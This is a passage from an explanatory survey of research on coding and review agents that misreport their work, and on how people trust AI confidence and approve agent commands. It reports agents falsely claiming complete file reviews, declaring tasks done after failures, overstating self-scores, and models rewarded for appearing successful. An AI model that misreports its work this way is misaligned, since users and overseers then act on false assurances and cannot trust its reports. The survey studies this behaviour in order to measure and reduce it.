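In a later version of the test, GPT-5.6 Sol still consistently overestimated its scores, sometimes giving itself a score in the mid-90s for work that scored below 50%. Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, usually underestimated itself, typically by more than 10 points. For example, it gave itself 86% on two programs that scored 99.5% and 96.7%. But Opus 5 was also doing much better work, and it seems to have become a better programmer without becoming much better at recognizing when its work has failed badly. On the source code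 of PHP, a programming language, both models guessed about 70%, but they scored 7% and 14.5%.

All of these estimates are figures the agents stated in words. Probes of a model's activations, described earlier, may extract more information. Researchers have also trained agents to predict their own failures, with results covered later.

### Mistaken beliefs and misleading reports

Users usually get a closing report rather than a percentage. The report may be false because the agent has good but insufficient evidence of success, in which case the agent holds a mistaken belief, to the extent that a model has beliefs. Or the report may contradict the agent's own record, for example by claiming that the agent read a file it never opened. Such a report misleads the user whether or not the model intends to deceive.

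Passing tests can mislead an agent about whether it has completed a task. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) compared four coding agents and found that two, Claude Code and Codex CLI, ran the tests before their final message in all 288 steps examined. The study still confirmed 13 overclaims across the four agents. In one, OpenCode reported that its single test passed, but its code passed none of the three hidden tests. OpenCode's claim about its test may well have been true, but the test wasn't very demanding.

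Misleading reports are easier to measure when the task is to read files, because the record shows which ones the agent opened. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to review collections of files in five scenarios, such as a security audit and a check of mathematical proofs. All the files fitted within the models' memory limits. The researchers counted a file as opened if the agent saw even one line unique to it, and they asked the agent in the prompt to describe how much it had covered.

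In 67.9% of the 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unopened. In 52.8% of these incomplete reviews, the agent explicitly claimed that the review was complete, and in another 27.5% it didn't mention the unopened files. The table shows the outcomes for five of the models, all from 2026, as a share of all of each model's runs.

| Model | Opened every file | Admitted a gap | Didn't mention the gap | Claimed a complete review |
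|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 13% | 1% | 39% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41% | 3% | 22% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 25% | 0% | 36% |
| Grok-4.6 | 18% | 20% | 54% | 8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 15% | 30% | 55% |

Gemini refused three of the scenarios, so its row covers only 40 runs.

Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects that Smyth and colleagues had planted in the files, while agents that opened every file missed 32.4%.

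Smyth and colleagues designed the reviews to be long and tedious, after finding that simpler collections didn't reliably produce the behavior, so the percentages don't show how often it happens in everyday work. Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, assigned each report to a category.

Some of the misleading reports may still have begun as mistakes. An agent can give part of a job to subagents, or helper agents, and then repeat what they report. Smyth and colleagues quote Anthropic's admission that Opus 5 can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them. In a further 1,200 runs with six of the models, they either required or prohibited the use of subagents. Agents required to use them were more likely to open every file, but when a review was still incomplete, 83 to 100% of the reports, depending on the model, did not disclose it. In such cases the main agent may have accepted its subagents'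 claims, but the user still receives a false assurance.

### Reports from real work

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence for ordinary use. It compares 435 reports, sampled from recorded sessions between developers and coding agents, with the record of the work up to that point. Of these reports, 37.24% contained at least one claim that the record contradicted or didn't support.

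That figure includes minor errors and doesn't mean that 37% of the jobs failed. One agent reported that a list of pending tasks had grown from 6 to 14, when it had created 4 and the total was 10. But in a separate set of 339 false or unsupported claims that agents conceded after a user objected, 69.3% overstated what the work had achieved.

Many of these claims came with real evidence, but the evidence didn't show that the task was complete. In one case, an agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result to the wrong repository and reported "Done." The change the user had asked for was still missing. In another, an agent ran a program that checks code for errors but kept only the line of output giving the number of files checked. It then reported "All clean," but a later check found a formatting error. The agent had filtered out the lines that might have shown the result,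 so it had no record of whether the code had passed. Its report falls somewhere between a mistaken belief and a misleading claim.

Sorting out such a claim took an average of 4.3 more messages from the user and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent time, though half the cases took less than six minutes. These figures include only cases that a user noticed, so they leave out anyone who accepted a false report without checking.

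In many cases, a model could have corrected the agent's report using information the agent already had in the record. When Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) a report, the record and a guide to common kinds of false claim, it flagged 87% of the false or unsupported claims. With only a simple request to find such claims, it flagged 60%.

Reading the report without checking each claim works much less well. Advani asked five older models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, whether customer-service agents had completed their tasks. None achieved an AUROC above 0.65 at separating false claims of success from real successes, even with the full task specification. Confident closing language made the models more likely to judge a task complete, whether or not it was.

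Admissions of failure seem more reliable than claims of success. *AgentSWE* (2026) had coding agents build or improve other agents and compared their final reports with the record. Nine reports contradicted the record, and all of them claimed completion, while none of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure did so. In one of the nine, GPT-5.6 Sol reported that the final version of its program produced the required output in two test cases, but the file it delivered differed from every version it had run. The numbers are small, but they suggest that a user with limited time should check reports of complete success.

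### Are the reports becoming more honest?

Anthropic's own tests show a large improvement in how honestly its models summarize a coding session in which tests failed and features were missing. According to Digital Applied's (2026) summary of the company's June 2026 system card, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote dishonest summaries 65.2% of the time, compared with 4.6% for Claude Fable 5 and 3.7% for Claude Opus 4.8.

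Yet Fable 5 also misled the user in about three-quarters of its incomplete file reviews. A failed test leaves an error message in the session, which the agent only has to repeat to give an honest summary, but an unopened file leaves no message, so the agent has to compare what it did with what the user asked for. The improvement may therefore be greatest for failures that produce an error message and much smaller for those that don't.

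Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 is less likely than earlier models to falsely claim to have completed a task. It also reports that Mythos 5.1 is less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models, in that it more often follows instructions to assert something false when it judges the harm to be low. Anthropic ran these tests itself, and Smyth and colleagues' experiment predates both models.

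OpenAI has tried to train this behavior away. Smyth and colleagues report that the company blamed false claims by o3, its 2025 reasoning model, on graders that rewarded attempts for looking successful. It then trained the model on impossible tasks and rewarded it for admitting failure. The later GPT-5.6 models still misled the user in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews. Smyth and colleagues suspect that the reward for seeming to finish is present throughout post-training, so a narrow correction can't remove it, but they didn't test this. Training an agent to admit that a task is impossible may also do little to make it admit that it hasn't finished a task that is possible but tedious.

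## How do people read the confidence in an assistant's answer?

Researchers have varied the wording, length and confidence scores of AI answers to see how people respond. In the experiments below, participants answered trivia and multiple-choice questions, solved logic puzzles or identified photographs. None of the experiments used commands or procedures. Participants often knew too little to judge the advice on its merits.

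### Plain statements and hedges

Zhou and colleagues, who found that raters mark down hedged answers, also tested how people act on them. Twenty-five people in the United States each saw 106 questions about capital cities, chosen because few people know the answers. For each question, an AI named Marvin gave only the opening of a reply, such as "I think it's", without the city's name. The participants had only this phrasing to go by when they chose whether to rely on Marvin's answer or look it up later.

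Participants relied on answers with phrases of certainty, such as "I'm certain it's", nearly 90% of the time, and chose to look up about 90% of the hedged answers. They relied on answers with plain openings, such as "The answer is", as often as on the emphatic ones. When the phrasing fell between a hedge and a statement of certainty, some participants relied on the answer and others did not.

An assistant that never mentions its confidence will seem certain of everything. When Zhou and colleagues tested models in 2023 with prompts that simply asked the question, only about 5% of the answers contained any marker of confidence.

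### The effect of a few early mistakes

In the next experiment, three new groups of 25 people saw Marvin's full answers over 50 rounds and got feedback after each choice. They earned a point for relying on a right answer, lost a point for relying on a wrong one, and earned nothing for looking the answer up.

For one group, Marvin sounded certain only when it was right and hedged only when it was wrong. These people made the right choice 97% of the time. After about 20 rounds, they relied on 99% of the answers marked certain and about 1% of the hedged ones.

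For another group, Marvin gave five wrong answers marked certain in the first 20 rounds. Only 66% of its answers marked certain were right in those rounds, but people relied on 81% of them, including 73% of the wrong ones. People who didn't know the capitals would still have scored best by relying on every answer marked certain, because relying on an answer with a 66% chance of being right earned 0.66 − 0.34 = 0.32 points on average, and looking it up earned nothing.

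The effect also lasted, which is more worrying. In the last 30 rounds, Marvin's phrasing matched its accuracy again, yet this group made the right choice only 86% of the time. The third group, which had seen five correct but hedged answers, recovered to 98%.

The hedged answers were all wrong, and the people who had seen confident mistakes also relied on 9% of them, compared with 3% in the other group. That is too few to explain an error rate of 14%, so they probably also looked up many correct answers that were marked certain. A few confident mistakes can mislead people and then make them slower to accept good answers later. However, the groups were small, and the researchers excluded the lowest-scoring 20% of participants to filter out people who weren't trying.

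### Hedges in other languages

*Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025) repeated the first test with people who spoke English and either French, German or Japanese, with 45 people for each language pair. Each person saw 30 hard geography questions in English and 30 in the other language, so the researchers could compare how the same person read both.

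The table combines the results with a separate test of GPT-4o on multiple-choice questions. The last row, the product of the first two, estimates how often someone who sees an answer marked certain will rely on it and be misled.

| | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People relied on answers marked certain | 66% | 55% | 62% | 79% |
| GPT-4o's answers marked certain were wrong | 11% | 16% | 15% | 15% |
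| Estimated chance of being misled | 7% | 9% | 10% | 12% |

GPT-4o hedged in 59% of its Japanese answers, more than in the other languages. The extra hedging may not protect Japanese speakers, because the same people relied on hedged answers more often in Japanese than in English. Japanese speakers hedge more in general, so a hedge may convey less doubt to them. Warnings could also convey less doubt in any language if an assistant added one to every command, though this experiment didn't test that.

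The last row is a rough estimate. It assumes people rely on right and wrong answers equally often, and it combines reliance rates from geography questions with error rates from other subjects. It also leaves out plain statements, which people tend to trust at least as much as emphatic ones.

The English figure of 66% is far below the nearly 90% that Zhou and colleagues found, although both experiments used hard geography questions and showed only the opening of each answer. The gap suggests that the 90% figure depends on the details of the experiment. It doesn't show that people have become more careful, because the participants and the phrases were different.

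### Longer explanations

Steyvers and colleagues compared the effects of wording and length in the study described earlier, in which people estimated the chance that a model's answer was right. The 301 participants each saw 40 questions. The researchers chose questions on which the models' token probabilities ranged from low to high, so the models got only 50 to 63% of them right.

In one set of experiments, the models wrote nine versions of each explanation, combining three levels of certainty with three lengths. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words, and its short ones had a median of 34. The shortest versions gave no reasons, only a sentence such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]."

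People's estimates were lowest for "not sure", higher for "somewhat sure" and highest for "sure". They also rose with the length of the explanation, although the extra length didn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones. The AUROC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for a single sentence with no reasons.

Most participants lacked the knowledge to test an explanation. On the multiple-choice questions, they also gave their own answers after reading the model's, and agreed with the model 82% of the time. With GPT-3.5's help, they got 51% right, about the same as GPT-3.5 on its own (52%). When people disagreed with a model, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time.

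An explanation can also create unjustified doubt. In one example, GPT-3.5 answered a question about two carts that collide and stick together. It correctly said that they have the same velocity after the collision. But the researchers had instructed it to sound unsure, so it added that the carts might be moving in different directions, which is impossible if they are stuck together.

The wording in these experiments was unrelated to how likely the model was to be right. To see how people might respond if the two were linked, Steyvers and colleagues reanalyzed the data, keeping only the estimates from cases where the wording happened to match the token probability, such as "not sure" when the probability was low. In this subset, people's estimates were closer to the models' real accuracy and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Nobody in the experiments used an assistant whose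 wording consistently matched its token probability, but the result suggests that people can make good use of hedges that reflect the model's uncertainty.

### Confidence labels and percentages

An inaccurate confidence score misleads people too, even though a score may seem harder to misread than a phrase. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with five possible answers each. People answered each puzzle alone, then saw advice from a simulated AI, labelled high, medium or low confidence, and could change their answer. The researchers avoided percentages because people interpret them differently. One earlier study had treated 75% as high confidence and another as medium.

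The advice was right for 10 of the 20 puzzles, whereas people in a pilot study had solved only about 26% unaided. Eight puzzles had helpful confidence labels, which were high for right advice and low for wrong advice. Seven had reversed labels, and the other five had medium ones. After seeing the advice, people's accuracy rose by 20 percentage points on the puzzles with helpful labels and by 2 points on those with reversed labels.

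Reversed confidence labels caused two kinds of error. People who started with the right answer were more likely to abandon it for wrong advice when that advice was labeled high-confidence. When right advice was labeled low-confidence, most people who started with a wrong answer still ended with one.

People also rated the advice as more useful when its confidence label was high (2.48 on a four-point scale) than when it was low (1.87). Whether the label was deserved made much less difference (2.21 compared with 2.09).

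The 18-point difference in accuracy gains probably overstates the harm from ordinary overconfidence. Reversed labels steer people towards wrong answers, while an overconfident assistant is more likely to express high confidence in everything. Everyone also saw the same puzzles with the same labels in the same order, so one set of puzzles may have been harder than the other.

People sometimes made better decisions when an AI appeared more confident than it should have been, according to work by Vodrahalli and colleagues that Fregosi and colleagues cite. This could happen when people would otherwise ignore good advice.

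Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, tested a milder error. Participants judged whether a photo showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. They made a first guess, saw an AI's choice and its confidence as a percentage, and then gave a final answer. The AI was right 70% of the time for everyone, but its average confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group. Each participant did 10 practice photos and then 30 more. Without help, people identify about 65% of these photos correctly.

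Only 26% of those with the overconfident AI recognized that its scores were too high, and most people thought they were about right. This group improved on its first guesses by 7.2 percentage points, compared with 11.9 points for the group with accurate scores. If both groups started near 65% accuracy, people with accurate scores would have reached about 77%, well above the AI's own 70%, and people with inflated scores about 72%. The 10-point exaggeration would then have removed most of the benefit of combining a person with an AI.

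People probably switch to the AI's answer when its confidence seems higher than their own. Adding 10 points to every confidence score made them switch more often, including when the AI was wrong. Scores that were too low did about as much harm, because people kept their own wrong guesses.

### Telling people that the scores are wrong

If people can't see that an AI is overconfident, one solution is to tell them. Li and colleagues tried this in a second experiment with another 126 people. Before the practice photos, participants read whether the AI's scores were too high, too low or accurate. They also got feedback after each practice photo and saw overall results after the practice.

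With the warning, more people with the overconfident AI recognized the problem (74%), but their results barely improved. Each cell in the table gives the figure without the warning and feedback, then with them.

| AI's average confidence | Switched to wrong advice | Did not switch to right advice | Gain in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | 30% → 32% | 83% → 80% | 6.5 → 7.0 |
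| 70% (accurate) | 28% → 29% | 73% → 73% | 11.9 → 12.5 |
| 80% (too high) | 41% → 32% | 73% → 80% | 7.2 → 8.0 |

The figures for right advice are high partly because they seem to include photos on which the person already agreed with the AI, so the differences between groups are more informative than the figures themselves.

With the overconfident AI, people accepted wrong advice less often but rejected right advice more often, and the two changes nearly cancelled out. Average trust in the AI's choices of city also fell from 5.2 to 4.4 on a seven-point scale, even though the choices were as accurate as before. People seem to have concluded that the AI was generally worse, when they could have lowered every confidence score by 10 points and otherwise used the advice as before.

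The warning may have contributed to this, but Li and colleagues introduced it together with the feedback, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The warning's example was an AI that claims 90% confidence and is right only 70% of the time, which is twice the exaggeration that people actually faced. A warning that gave the exact size of the error might work better. Telling someone who uses an assistant for commands that "it's often overconfident" is similarly imprecise, because it doesn't indicate which commands to doubt.

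### When an answer is always available

Access to AI advice reduced people's willingness to say "I don't know" from 44% to 3% and their accuracy from 27% to 9%, according to Constantin's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* (2026). The underlying paper, *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026), describes five experiments with 3,132 people in total.

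The headline figures come from different experiments. The fall from 44% to 3% was in an experiment with 310 people. The fall in accuracy is an average over the unpaid groups in three later experiments. Confidence rose from 30 to 76 on a 100-point scale in just one of those three, where the share of "I don't know" answers fell from 17% to 1%.

How the researchers chose the questions affects what the fall in accuracy means. All five experiments used the same six questions about small visual details in films, such as the color of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Online text rarely mentions such details, so a language model is likely to invent them. The researchers used Step 3.5 Flash, which got these questions wrong almost every time. Three better-known models (GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash) were often right, although all three failed on the hardest question. The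 fall to 9% therefore measures what happens to people's answers when the advice is nearly always wrong. It doesn't measure how often assistants are wrong or whether people would do better without them.

Some of that advice contained convincing details. When asked what vehicle the character Monica drives in the Italian comedy *Like a Cat on a Highway*, Step 3.5 Flash named a 2007 Fiat 500 instead of her Toyota Aygo and added that the car was a notable part of her practical nature.

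The clearest results come from an experiment in which 843 people could request advice on each of six questions. Some of them gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. The table gives the average share of questions with each outcome, with wrong answers calculated as the remainder.

| | Declined to answer | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
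| No AI, no money at stake | 32% | 28% | 40% |
| AI, no money at stake | 2% | 11% | 87% |
| No AI, money at stake | 41% | 27% | 32% |
| AI, money at stake | 8% | 16% | 76% |

People with access to the AI's advice answered more questions but got fewer right, so some must have given up answers they would otherwise have got right. This is unusual, because people tend to give other people's advice too little weight. In earlier research that Marcoccia and colleagues cite, people moved only about a third of the way towards an adviser's view.

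Marcoccia and colleagues argue that following the advice can't have been sensible delegation, because the advice was usually wrong, but the participants didn't know that. Someone who has had good results from chatbots has reason to expect another right answer, and with no money at stake, participants lost nothing by guessing wrong.

The groups that played for money provide better evidence, because answering paid off for them only if they had a better than 50% chance of being right. People with the AI still declined only 8% of the questions, and at these rates they lost about 6 cents per question on average, compared with half a cent for people without it. Money made them somewhat more careful. They requested advice on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3, and they got more answers right.

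In the last experiment, the advice appeared automatically, as AI summaries do in search results. With no money at stake, the share of questions people declined to answer fell from 35% to 1%, so the effect doesn't depend on people choosing to consult the AI.

None of the experiments varied how confident the advice sounded, so they can't show whether hedged advice would have led more people to answer "I don't know". They also didn't compare the AI with other sources. Birchtree's *Validate those AI answers, people*, a personal blog post, asks whether people would believe an inaccurate blog post by a human just as readily. If they would, the problem is less specific to AI, though an assistant can answer far more questions than any blog.

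### From trivia to commands

The finding about plain statements is the most likely to apply to commands. Assistants usually write commands as plain imperatives, and many users know as little about the options of `log show` as the participants knew about obscure capitals. The effect of length probably applies too, because assistants often explain each part of a command, and someone who can't check the explanation may still find it reassuring. The results for percentages matter less for now, because assistants rarely give a percentage with a command.

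The effect of having an answer available may also carry over to instructions. Someone without an assistant might read the manual, ask a colleague or leave the problem alone, while someone with an assistant has a command ready to paste. The size of the effect is hard to predict. A wrong answer about a film cost at most 10 cents, so people may be more careful with a command that could delete their files. But they may also be less careful, because running a command that looks harmless is often quicker than looking it up.

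Users can run a command and see the result, which they can't do with a trivia answer. Birchtree argues that this makes AI especially useful for programming, because a mistake shows up at once when the software doesn't do what it should. The mistake does show up at once when a command has an invented option, such as `hugo --time serve`. If users regularly saw the results of their commands, they might learn when to trust an assistant, much as participants in the experiment by Zhou and colleagues learned to read Marvin's phrasing within about 20 rounds.

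But that experiment gave people accurate feedback after every answer. Someone who runs commands learns only about the failures that they notice. Suppose a share s of an assistant's commands work, and a share q of the failures are silent. The user then sees an apparent success rate of

s + (1 − s) × q.

If 70% of the commands work and half of the failures are silent, 85% of the commands will seem to work. About 18% of those apparent successes (15 out of 85) are really failures.

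The gap can widen as an assistant improves. If a new version fixes most of the obvious errors but none of the silent ones, 80% of its commands might work, 5% might fail visibly and 15% might fail silently. The user would see the apparent success rate rise from 85% to 95% and might well check less often, although silent failures are as common as before. These numbers are illustrative, and none of the experiments above tested how trust changes when some failures stay hidden.

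Visible failures can also make people trust an assistant too little. After a few confident mistakes, participants in Zhou and colleagues' experiment seem to have become too suspicious of good answers, and those in Li and colleagues' experiment rejected more correct advice once they knew that the confidence scores were inflated. A user whose first two commands produce error messages may give up on the assistant, even if the next ten would have worked.

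The assistant can also influence how the user interprets the result. In Oakley's example, ChatGPT had said in advance what an empty result would mean, so a user who ran the 365-day search and got no results would have taken that as confirmation.

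## Do people catch errors in the steps they follow or approve?

People miss many errors even when they can run the code, handle the parts or refuse the command. But most of the evidence comes from programmers, and very little concerns people who paste commands from a chat window. The closest experiment, in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), tested whether people notice a clearly dangerous command that an agent tries to run. It didn't test whether they notice a harmless command that fails to do its job, like the 365-day search of the Mac's log.

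### Programming answers

*Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues, 2023) tested ChatGPT on 517 questions from Stack Overflow, a forum for programmers. The free version, which then ran on GPT-3.5, gave incorrect information in 52% of its answers. Nearly all of the sample code was valid, but much of it had faulty logic. ChatGPT wrote less about risks than people on the forum did, and many of its answers included phrases such as "this will certainly fix it."

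Twelve programmers compared 56 pairs of answers, each with one from ChatGPT and one from a human. They failed to recognize 39% of the incorrect answers as incorrect, even though they knew they had to judge correctness, had a second answer to compare and could run the code. All twelve tested code from at least one answer. They tended to miss errors when checking required a full programming setup or reading a lot of documentation. Seven said that ChatGPT's clear, insightful explanations had convinced them.

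The 52% figure comes from GPT-3.5, which is obsolete, so it doesn't describe current assistants. But programmers still report trouble spotting errors. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of these, 51% said they found it difficult to spot problems in plausible-looking code, and 39% said they often encountered plausible but incorrect output. The survey didn't measure how many errors they missed.

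A person can also test code successfully and still miss a serious fault. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) gave 47 people, mostly students, short security-related programming tasks. Thirty-three had an assistant based on Codex, an early OpenAI model for code, and 14 did not. Everyone could search the web. The table shows the share of each group that wrote a fully secure answer.

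| Task | With the assistant | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt text | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message | 3% | 21% |
| Open files from one folder only | 12% | 29% |
| Add an entry to a database | 36% | 50% |
| Convert a number to text, in the language C | 21% | 14% |

On every task, people with the assistant rated their answers as more secure, on average, than people without it did. Those who trusted the assistant more also tended to do worse. On the folder task, assistant users who wrote insecure code rated their trust in it at 4.0 on average, compared with 1.5 for those who wrote secure code, though the second group had only four people.

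One participant asked the assistant for code to sign a message and got code that was missing a line needed to load a library. An error message revealed the missing line, and the participant added it. The participant then wrote tests, which passed, and submitted an answer that was still insecure. The tests checked whether the code signed messages, but not whether an attacker could defeat the signature.

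The evidence that the assistant made people's code less secure is weaker than the table suggests. The comparison group had only 14 people, so each one accounts for seven percentage points. After Perry and colleagues adjusted for experience and security training, the overall difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056). *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (2024) reports that an experiment by Sandoval and colleagues, which used only C, found just 10% more security bugs among people with an assistant. Both experiments used early versions of Codex, so they don't show whether users of newer models still overestimate how secure their code is.

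### Instructions for physical products

In *Lost in Instructions*, Padma Reddy, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2026) watched seven blind people work with four products: a desk organizer, a ring light, a lamp timer and an alarm clock. The participants used AI tools such as ChatGPT and Be-My-AI, an app for blind users, to turn manuals full of diagrams into steps they could follow by touch. Only one person completed a task without help. The reported overall completion rate was 2.4%, which is one success in 42 attempts if operating and troubleshooting a device count separately.

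Some of the AI's details were false. For example, ChatGPT wrongly described a part in an assembly manual as "a metal mesh," so someone who relies on touch could search the box for a part that doesn't exist. More often, the instructions were unusable. About 80% of the responses relied on colors, labels or figures even when participants had asked for something they could feel. Participants spent 20 to 30% of their time asking the AI tools for clarification, and one gave up on the desk organizer.

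People using AI tools such as Be-My-AI often knew that something was wrong. After Be-My-AI kept using the manual's part labels, one person typed, "What the heck is A and B?" But the users couldn't work out the right step, and they checked their progress by sending photos to the same kinds of tools that had confused them. When they asked the experimenter for help instead, they got descriptions based on touch and a way to confirm each step, and needed nearly 80% fewer clarifications.

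The study doesn't show how much the AI's errors contributed to the low completion rate. Some of the manuals were poor, and no comparison group worked without AI. Sighted users could catch some of these errors more easily, because they could see that a part was made of wood.

Looking at a step helps less when it is wrong only because of an earlier one. In *RegulAR*, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2026) observed six people who wore headsets that displayed instructions for baking a mug cake or setting up a video meeting. The participants could ask an AI model for help, and the researchers had built in points where things would go wrong. People often stopped to ask "Is this right?" or "Can I move on?" Ye and colleagues note that an action can look fine on its own but violate a hidden prerequisite. Likewise, a command that deletes the original files after a backup is correct only if the backup worked.

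### Approving an agent's commands

Coding agents often ask for permission before they run a command. Users of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, accepted 93% of these requests according to the company's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to its August 2026 article.

A high approval rate doesn't show that users are careless, because most of the commands may be fine. If a share d of the commands are dangerous, and users reject a share c of the dangerous ones and a share f of the harmless ones, the overall rejection rate is

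d × c + (1 − d) × f.

Suppose 3% of commands are dangerous. A perfectly careful user rejects only those and approves the other 97%. A user who rejects 3% of commands at random also approves 97%, but lets through 97% of the dangerous ones. Researchers can tell these users apart only if they know which commands were dangerous.

Anthropic acknowledges that most requests are probably safe, but argues that a 97% approval rate is high enough to suggest that users click reflexively. As evidence, it notes that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval. That comparison isn't conclusive, since people can reject a safe plan because they prefer a different approach.

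The approval rate also leaves out commands that no longer trigger a request. According to the same article, 62% of users have used the mode that skips permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. Nearly half have written rules that automatically approve certain shell commands. Many of these rules allow any Python program to run, which gives the agent almost as much freedom as allowing every command.

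Anthropic's experiment provides more direct evidence. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers use Claude Code in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated but not what the study was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. Anthropic's automated check, which the company was about to make the default, blocked 89% of the same commands, so most were recognizable as dangerous.

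Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. People may pay less attention as requests accumulate. But people who click through quickly reach their fiftieth request sooner, so those who saw a dangerous command late may have been less careful from the start.

The 13.6% catch rate probably understates how well developers protect their own work. The testers had no files of their own at risk, and people who expect a test environment to be safe have less reason to read each request. Anthropic was also arguing for its own product, and the article doesn't report how often testers rejected harmless commands. But even if developers caught dangerous commands three times as often on their own projects, they would miss more than half.

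### What developers say about their own checking

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 people who use AI agents in software work and surveyed 115 more. They say no earlier study had examined how developers understand and decide on individual permission requests from coding agents. Of the 107 people who answered the permission questions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skim them and 20.6% approve by default. A third (33.6%) said they had become less careful over time.

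Skimming can be a sensible use of limited attention. In the survey, 76.6% of respondents said they look more closely at requests to write or delete files or to gain extra privileges. This works only if dangerous requests look different from routine ones. One interviewee had approved an action, and the agent did something different from what they expected.

Developers who review code carefully don't necessarily review commands carefully. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 61% of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers. The difference could be due to chance. Reviewing the code later wouldn't reveal a command that deleted data or exposed a password without changing the code.

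Developers who inspected the exact changes to the code less often approved destructive commands without close review. Wu and colleagues suggest that inspecting changes gives people something concrete to check, though more cautious developers may simply be the ones who both inspect changes and review commands closely.

People supervise agents differently as they gain experience. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* summarizes Anthropic usage data in which new users let Claude Code approve all of its own actions in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, so they may be watching the work as a whole instead of checking each command. The increase in automatic approval may partly reflect who keeps using the product, since people who distrust an agent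 are less likely to reach 750 sessions. Interrupting works only if the user can still prevent or repair the damage, which may not be possible after a command that deletes files.

### Approvals outside programming

People without a software background also approve actions that go beyond what they asked for. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people supervised an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. The assistant attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned tasks. Each approval request described the action in plain language, so participants didn't need to understand commands.

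The 34 people who decided on every action approved 94% of the required actions and 40% of the extra ones. Approving an extra action wasn't always a mistake. Thirty people approved the most popular one, a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which they might reasonably have welcomed. Excluding that call, the group approved 32% of the extra actions. Twelve people let the assistant permanently delete an old work timesheet, and 12 let it read private messages.

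Another group set rules in advance and received about 11 requests on average instead of 18, yet still approved 67% of the extra actions they had to decide on. The two groups' figures aren't fully comparable, because people who had chosen to block a category of action never saw those requests. But they suggest that too many requests aren't the only reason people approve things they didn't ask for.

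### One space in a command

One extra space can make a command destructive. In Bash, `rm *filename` deletes the files in the current folder whose names end in "filename". With the extra space, `rm * filename` deletes every file in the folder that isn't hidden, because Bash replaces an asterisk that stands alone with the names of all the non-hidden items. These include subfolders, but `rm` doesn't delete those without a further option.

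A misplaced space rarely changes the meaning of an English sentence, so people are used to reading past it. `rm *filename` and `rm * filename` are both valid commands, and the explanation "This removes the old files ending in filename" sounds equally plausible next to either one. But the second command deletes the other files in the directory too. If no file is called exactly "filename", it also reports that it can't find that file, and a user could easily conclude that the command did nothing when it has already deleted the rest.

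Even a careful reader may not be able to judge such a command from its text. If the folder contains only one file and its name ends in "filename", the two commands delete the same thing. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes this as a general problem with shell commands, because an approver who sees only the command can't tell what it will do in a particular workspace. Some of the people Salerno and colleagues interviewed were wary of commands with wildcards, such as the asterisk.

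### Does expertise help?

Expertise seems to help most when it matches the task. In the study of blind users, the only person who completed a task was a former carpenter, who assembled the ring light and most of the desk organizer. People with as much or more experience with AI tools didn't do as well. But the carpenter did no better than the others with the timer or the alarm clock.

The evidence on whether expertise helps programmers catch errors is mixed. In the experiment by Perry and colleagues, people with security experience copied 7% of the assistant's outputs on the database task, compared with 25% for people without it, but they copied slightly more than the others on the message-signing task. In the study by Kabir and colleagues, six of the twelve programmers blamed missed errors on their own lack of expertise. The researchers found no significant link between expertise and missed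 errors, though with so few participants they could easily have missed one.

Experts also make mistakes when they see wrong advice. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors and online workers judged tutoring with labels from an AI. When the label was wrong, the tutors answered wrongly 66% of the time and the online workers 75.5%.

Knowing about the risks in general may not make people much more careful about what they approve. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 70% of developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who reported none. Heavy users may hear about more problems and also approve more requests, but the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The survey can't show whether knowing about problems changes behavior.

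### Time pressure and repeated success

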